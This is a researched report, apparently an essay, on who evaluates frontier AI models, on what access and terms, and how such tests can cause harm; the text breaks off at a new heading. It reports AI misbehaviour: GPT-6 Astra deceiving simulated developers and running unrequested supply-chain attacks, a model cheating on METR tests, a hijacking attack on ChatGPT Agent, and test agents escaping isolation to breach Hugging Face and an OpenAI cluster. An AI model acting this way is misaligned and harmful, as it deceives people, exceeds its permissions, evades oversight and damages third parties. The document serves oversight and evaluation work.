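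AISI also publishes blog posts on individual models, technical papers and a regular *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The government's summary of the first edition, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The report makes no policy recommendations. According to Mint, staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, so they can't freely publish what they learn about an unreleased model.

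### What GPT-6 Astra did unasked

AISI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra illustrates what the institute's access makes possible. AISI got the model before its public release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) switched off. It gave Astra a security test inside a simulation and checked whether the model attacked anything outside the test's scope.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how Astra created fake identities to deceive simulated developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

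These percentages measure propensity, not capability, because nobody asked the models to attack. GPT-5.5's zero therefore doesn't show that it would have failed if told to try. But a model also needs enough skill to finish an attack it starts, so greater skill might explain part of Astra's higher rate. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity of any kind more often than the older models.

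The difference between Astra and Sol is probably not due to chance. If AISI ran both models equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits these percentages is 48 each, with Astra completing 14 attacks and Sol completing 3. If the two models were equally likely to complete an attack, a gap that large would appear less than 1% of the time.

It is less clear whether Astra knew the attacks were off limits. When AISI reworded the instructions to limit the test to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that a human probably hadn't written the reply.

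AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have detected signs that it was in a simulation. AISI concluded only that the model could possibly attempt such attacks outside one. OpenAI's normal safeguards are designed to block such attacks, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the public version would succeed.

OpenAI's own safety overview is more favourable. In realistic tests of browsing and office work, the company found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better in office work and worse in a hacking exercise. A customer who read only OpenAI's overview might not expect the hacking result, so it was useful for AISI to publish it.

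### The American center

The American institute now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has always relied on voluntary cooperation. Under its original name, the AI Safety Institute, it joined AISI in testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024.

Its staff found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The flaws seemed useless at first because of the product's other protections. The staff then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combination worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had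 logged in.

In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with other developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. But its position was already weakening. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took details of the new agreements off its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

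The center's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI still came out in July, and found that the Chinese model was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. The comparison is useful to anyone deciding whether to use Kimi K3. But if the center publishes only its assessments of Chinese models, the public will learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

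The center's findings have also had little influence on major decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models a few days before the government imposed export controls on them, but, according to Transformer, the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among the president's advisers. A bill before Congress in the summer, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center's existing role into law and authorise $20 million for it. The bill would make the center harder to abolish but wouldn't oblige anyone to act on its results.

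By November the center had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Both could happen, but the center publishes so little that outsiders have no good way to check whether anyone has changed its conclusions.

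The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In July 2026, NIST, the center's parent institute, also launched a separate platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The platform may improve ordinary benchmarks, but it doesn't replace published tests of dangerous capabilities.

### The European Union, China and the international network

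The European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has a stronger legal position. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 of the Act lets the office evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies with the law. The office can also evaluate the most powerful models for risks to the EU as a whole, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it.

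Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can't decline to take part in an evaluation, as it can in Britain. However, the Act doesn't require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, so the public may already be using the model when an investigation begins. Besides legal powers, the office needs staff who can run difficult tests. Britain's AISI, by contrast, has plenty of expertise but no power to demand access to a model.

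Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. Many of them cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice. In a joint exercise in July 2025, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Exercises like this let small institutes learn from larger ones and show where the same test gives different results. But the network can't require developers to share their models, so members depend on their own agreements or laws for access.

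China has no single institute that closely matches AISI. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) mentions a Chinese AI Safety Network among the bodies that AISI inspired. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, has published some of the most detailed tests, including Liu and colleagues' comparison of thirteen models on hacking, persuasion and self-replication. But published research doesn't show what the Chinese government tests privately, or whether a bad result can delay a release.

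### Goodwill, politics and secrecy

In August 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. A month later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI regained access after 17 days.

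On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was. AISI also lacked access to at least one important model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, when it was released. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access at that point.

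The interruption lasted two and a half weeks, which is a long time for an institute that may get a model only shortly before its release. It also showed that a foreign government can intervene even when a developer wants to cooperate. A committee of MPs had warned in July that Britain risked losing access to technology "at the whim of its partners", in the words of the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah.

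Mandates can change just as suddenly. Kyle narrowed AISI's remit in one speech, and the American center lost a director within days and its right to publish within months. AISI has been steadier. It has kept testing through two changes of prime minister and a move between departments. No statute protects it, so its stability may be due more to its reputation than to its legal position.

The institutes' secrecy is harder to judge. They have to keep some results private, because a precise account of how a model helps someone make a virus would help others try. Developers would also be less willing to share unreleased models if their rivals could read the details. But readers can't tell whether an unpublished result was dangerous, commercially sensitive or merely embarrassing. AISI's Astra report is some evidence that the institute will publish findings a developer would dislike. There is little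 recent evidence either way for the American center.

### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

The Labour Party won the 2024 election promising binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In January 2025, the government said it would soon consult on a law and put AISI on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). By the end of that year, it had not introduced a bill. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that when more than 100 parliamentarians called for tighter rules that December, the technology department replied that existing regulators already covered AI.

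Ministers have since become more open to a law but have not committed to one. Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually play a part. In August, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, he said the government would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

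Pressure for a law grew in the autumn. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models. The committee argued that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access before release, or that anyone will act when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

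The select committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains how the work would be divided. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator could require independent checks, pause dangerous training or block a release. The LabourList article had suggested making AISI itself the regulator. That would put the existing experts in charge, but companies might share less with testers who could also punish them, which is a good reason to keep testing and regulation separate.

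Opponents of an immediate law can point out that the science of testing is still immature. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that a frontier AI regulator may eventually be needed, but describes a debate over whether to create one soon or wait for better standards. A law that named particular tests could quickly become outdated, as AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy suggests, but requiring access and leaving the choice of tests to experts would mostly avoid this problem.

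Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the government's position to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he cited a letter in which AISI wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree in 2027 on four guardrails, one of which would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government has put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but didn't announce any requirement to accept it.

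Compulsory testing would give AISI a firmer basis for requesting access to models. Britain could forbid companies to sell untested models to British customers, but it would struggle to obtain a model that an American company uses only internally, and British law couldn't override an instruction from the White House. In a repeat of September's dispute, a developer might have to delay its British launch until the White House relented. This would at least prevent the public from getting a model before AISI does, though the delay would hurt British businesses.

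## What do invited evaluators see, and on what terms?

Developers also invite private organisations, many of them small nonprofits, to test models before release or to examine models that only the developer's staff use. Both sides must agree on what the evaluator can examine, for how long, and how much of the result will be made public. In 2026 these arrangements ranged from four days of testing to working at a desk in the developer's office.

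### Who gets invited

The best-known evaluators specialise. METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizon, studies what models can do by themselves. It also reviews developers' risk reports and attacks their monitoring systems to find weaknesses. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, investigates behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and makes software for analysing the long records that AI agents produce.

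Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Irregular, the company that built the FrontierCyber challenges, tests models' hacking ability, and the nonprofit SecureBio tests their knowledge of biology.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), lists reasons for developers to invite such organisations, drawn from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Outsiders can confirm that a developer's tests are sound, apply their own methods to the developer's safety claims, and supply skills or staff that the developer lacks. A short biology test by SecureBio mostly supplies skills. Checking the developer's tests requires much more access, because the evaluator has to see how they were done as well as the model itself.

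### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate three things a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Question it, read its reasoning, switch off refusals and filters, and try earlier checkpoints | Also train it further and see the probabilities behind its output | Also inspect and alter its internal activity |
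| Information | Topics covered in training, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal results, and details of safeguards | Also how the developer ran its own tests | Also a breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The probabilities available at AL2 can save a lot of testing. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next and then picks one, so anyone who can see these numbers can calculate how likely a particular answer is. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of giving a short, dangerous answer. An evaluator who can only ask the question would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while one who can see the probabilities could calculate the 0.1% almost immediately. This doesn't work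 for a long hacking task, because a model could complete it in too many ways for an evaluator to add up their probabilities.

At AL3, evaluators can look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity, where they may be harder to hide than in its answers. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such methods on a closed model. They thought developers could already provide AL2, since evaluators could work through a controlled connection that keeps the model on the company's servers.

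The levels are an attempt to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining exactly what that is, though it treats 20 business days as an appropriate length of time for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the code, but acknowledge that others could read the code differently.

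### A few days before release

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which cheating ruined the time-horizon estimate, shows what a typical pre-release evaluator gets. According to METR, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a version without its usual guardrails, along with the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness, and updated answers to a METR questionnaire. This covers most of the model access in AL1 and some of the information. Developers sometimes provide early checkpoints too. OpenAI says in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave them to outside testers of o3.

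Short tests give evaluators less time than AL1 requires. External evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra in five business days, reduced the scope of its assessment, and then got only four. Four days is a fifth of the time in the European code. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

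In so short a time, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones, adapt a harness to the model, or repeat a test that went wrong. This matters most when the result is reassuring, because a model that failed might have succeeded with better elicitation.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that more information or deeper access to the model can partly make up for a short test. During a longer test of 20 business days, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators describe a version nobody will use. But evaluators could start on an early checkpoint and spend the last few days checking whether their findings still hold for the final one.

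The contract also affects what the public learns. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about the testing. The approved post reported that Sol cheated an unusual amount, so the review evidently didn't remove everything unflattering, but readers can't tell what an earlier draft contained.

### Examining the company

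Tests tied to a release miss models that a company uses only internally, and they reveal little about how the company supervises them. METR has therefore also reviewed developers' own risk assessments. To review a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2025) received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and written answers to questions. It also interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers a later report, mentions five passages left out of the public version and responses to more than two dozen questions.

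METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended this approach to several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies approved which non-public details it could include. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for product releases, which should make it less rushed.

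Some evaluators have also worked on the developers' premises. METR sent a staff member to attack Anthropic's monitoring systems for three weeks, and published the results in March 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to do the same at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes.

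Developers have reasons to be careful. Reuters reported that they worry about evaluators taking trade secrets to rivals. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google funded, list seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model and stolen login details. Attackers also target evaluators. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they hadn't reached any sensitive information. These risks justify company laptops and a ban on copying files, but they don't explain why an evaluator shouldn't be able to say that a redaction took place.

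### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

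Transluce has published the most detailed terms. Its task is to judge whether OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, catch problems such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score through an unintended shortcut). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the arrangement:

- Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI has to approve each of them. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
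- They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning.
- They can read selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents setting out OpenAI's case that its models are safe.
- They can ask for more access. OpenAI decides, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.
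- Transluce receives no fee. OpenAI pays for the computing power and supplies devices and a workspace.
- OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models.

On Charnock and colleagues' scale, this is roughly AL1 access to the models, plus some of the transcripts and internal documents that belong to AL3. Six weeks is about 30 business days, minus the late-December holidays, so the pilot also exceeds the 20-day mark. The comparison is rough because they designed the scale for dangerous-capability evaluations.

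The ban on publishing results about models used only inside the company is the most serious restriction, because the public has no other way to learn about those models. Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. The committee sits above OpenAI's management, but reporting to it doesn't inform customers, journalists or members of Congress.

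Apollo has more people and more time, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
3. Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
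4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

The claim about detection matters for the rest because, if a model could plan sabotage without leaving a trace in its reasoning, a lack of recorded attempts would be poor evidence that it had never made one. Apollo will publish one report on what training encouraged and another on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

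Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week in October. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's records. If it can't get the records, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits its conclusions.

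The rule has some merit, since without it Apollo might publish a false accusation based on an employee's mistake. But an evaluator could guard against that by describing a claim as unconfirmed, as a newspaper would. Under the rule, readers might learn that OpenAI refused to attest to something without learning what it was.

METR's work centres on OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, records of training and testing, and reports from the monitoring system, and choose its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring system itself.

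Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the work will be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that independent experimenters would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Goodfire will examine models' internal activity to monitor training runs and find faults in them. This is close to a kind of access that, as of January, Charnock and colleagues had not seen any outsider use on a closed model. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he has a point. An organisation that helps a developer fix its models may find important problems, but it isn't primarily checking the developer on the public's behalf.

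### Is this "employee-like" access?

The announcement disappointed many safety researchers. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

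Such conversations can reveal problems that an evaluator wouldn't have known to look for. Official documents are a poor substitute because someone has already decided what belongs in them. An engineer who thinks a safety test is badly designed may message a colleague about it long before the criticism appears in a report, if it ever does. And an employee with a serious concern is the least likely to want a manager involved.

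Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate and sets different terms for each. The stronger objection is that OpenAI sets the limits, since different terms aren't necessarily a fault. A team studying monitoring needs different material from one studying a model's internal activity.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it includes some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

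Both descriptions can be accurate, but the access isn't what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and METR is getting less than it asked for. OpenAI presented the pilots as supporting its commitments under a voluntary White House accord, and Mowshowitz notes that the company didn't mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. He still welcomes the pilots. The terms are better than in July in one respect, because Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do independently after the monitoring exercise. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access, though it and OpenAI haven't settled the details.

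### Anthropic's pledge so far

Anthropic has come closer to its promise. On 15 October it announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about a few excluded subjects.

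| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with staff | Open, except on excluded subjects | Free with approved staff; OpenAI must be involved for others | With approved researchers |
| What the company can have removed | Material in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
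| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Organisations in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and has held early talks with other organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

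Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound a little more binding than it is, because bank examiners work for a regulator and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic volunteered for this and could stop.

Six people also can't cover everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that a team this small will spend most of its capacity keeping up with documents and still leave some unreviewed. Three outside researchers already had this problem when they spent six days on site at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they acknowledged was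 significantly worse than a person's.

METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It had been reviewing such reports since 2025, when it had far less access. It is too early to say how Anthropic will react to a damaging report. METR should publish what it didn't examine as well as what it found.

### Who pays

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC (2026) whether an evaluator would lose business after an unfavourable report. Many of the main evaluators avoid the most direct form of this problem by refusing fees. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them.

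Philanthropy has paid for much of the work instead. In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a group of donors, committed about $38 million to a joint project by METR and the research organisation RAND, according to RAND (2024). Two months later, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million a year, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time fundraising.

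METR's financial position has since improved a great deal. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million in the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. But a well-funded evaluator can afford to turn down a bad contract, and METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff to pay.

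Accenture's position is different because Anthropic pays it directly for the embedded work, which Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, carries out. Accenture also has a separate business relationship in which it promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found no mention of this potential conflict of interest in either company's press release. Anthropic later listed four conditions for evaluating frontier models: expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence from the developer. Accenture doesn't seem to meet the condition on finances. SecureBio and others in the bottom tier also fall short of the four conditions, because they aren't free to publish.

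Anthropic said that it was paying Accenture because the work was urgent, that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. A pooled fund would help if someone other than the developers chose the evaluators. If each company still chose its own, evaluators would have almost as much reason to please that company as they do now.

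Evaluators that take no money from developers still depend on them for the access their work requires. METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

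His description fits SecureBio's four days well, but it fits METR's agreement with Anthropic less well, since METR got the right to publish without approval. Public promises may have strengthened evaluators' position somewhat, because a company that has pledged to admit independent evaluators needs ones that people trust, and few exist.

### Who knows whom

Personal ties between evaluators and AI companies are hard to avoid because the field is small. METR, whose founder used to work at OpenAI, shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies. It has disclosed that some people who worked directly on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff, and it says it has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise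 will probably have met during their careers. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave evaluations to people who understand the models less well, so disclosure is probably the better remedy.

Evaluators and developers also work together on research. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for scheming that the company developed with Apollo, and an early method for reducing it. Apollo is now assessing whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their developers. If that training uses methods that Apollo helped to study, Apollo will partly be judging its own work. Goodfire could have had an even closer tie to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

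Developers' employees may also risk their jobs through their contact with evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed Balesni and Korbak's account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

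The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The two accounts may describe the same conduct, because an employee who tells an evaluator more than the company has approved is also mishandling confidential information under the company's rules. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to third parties. If many employees feel that way, evaluators will learn less from them, whether or not the dismissals were justified. Korbak later called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He has an obvious grievance, but he had inside knowledge of the earlier collaboration.

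### A standard for disclosure

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has written AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It calls for evaluators to have enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation. Where relevant, it also recommends that they receive the model's standing instructions, information about its training, the developer's own results and a list of known vulnerabilities. Evaluators who use the standard answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to SecureBio's disclosure, the standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

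AEF-1 is voluntary, and the forum can't make a developer grant anything. The standard is useful mostly because it makes the conditions of an evaluation public. The public knows that SecureBio had four days with Astra because SecureBio filled in the form. If every evaluator did the same, readers could discount rushed tests, and a developer that regularly allowed too little time would become known for it. Transluce has promised to use the standard in its report on OpenAI. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the forum, is also Transluce's head of governance, so evaluators are largely setting the rules for themselves. That is less worrying than it would be in many industries, because most of the rules commit evaluators to disclosing more about their own work.

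Charnock and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the European code specifies when an evaluator needs each kind of access. Each evaluator therefore still has to negotiate what counts as "sufficient" access, and a small nonprofit with a week until the release date can't negotiate for long.

### The four kinds of evaluator compared

Terms vary a great deal within each group, especially among invited evaluators, so the table gives the usual position.

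| | Developer's own team | Outsider with public access | Government institute | Invited private evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Every version of the model, its training data and records of internal use | Public versions of closed models; full access to open-weight ones | Often unreleased models with safeguards off, but usually only if the developer agrees | From questioning one model to internal tools, records and staff |
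| Time | Throughout training and use | As long as it likes, after release | Often short before release; as long as it likes afterwards | Days or weeks before release; up to several months when embedded |
| Funding | The developer | Mostly donors | Taxpayers | Donors, or fees from developers |
| Freedom to publish | The company decides | Almost complete | Limited by confidentiality agreements, national security and sometimes politics | From needing the developer's approval to narrow redactions only |
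| Main blind spot | Problems that the company has a reason to overlook | Internal models, and the reasons a closed model fails | Models and internal practices that developers don't share | Anything outside the agreed scope |

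## Can the tests themselves do harm?

In a realistic hacking test, the tester tells a capable agent to break into something, usually switches off the filters that would stop it, and scores it on whether it gets in. Only the barriers around the test then keep the agent away from real computers, and they have to withstand hacking skills that the tester hasn't measured yet. If someone misconfigures the barriers, or the agent hacks better than expected, the test can turn into a real attack, as happened several times in 2026.

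### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw to obtain a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another, but they could install software through an internal package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used this service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Some then attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, using previously unknown flaws in its software and login credentials they had found online.

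Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took production credentials, four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. In less than 13 hours, they went from one server to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

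Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. After agents overloaded the package service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board within a day.

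Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own role on 20 July, while investigating a separate alarm about its internal systems.

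### An open connection

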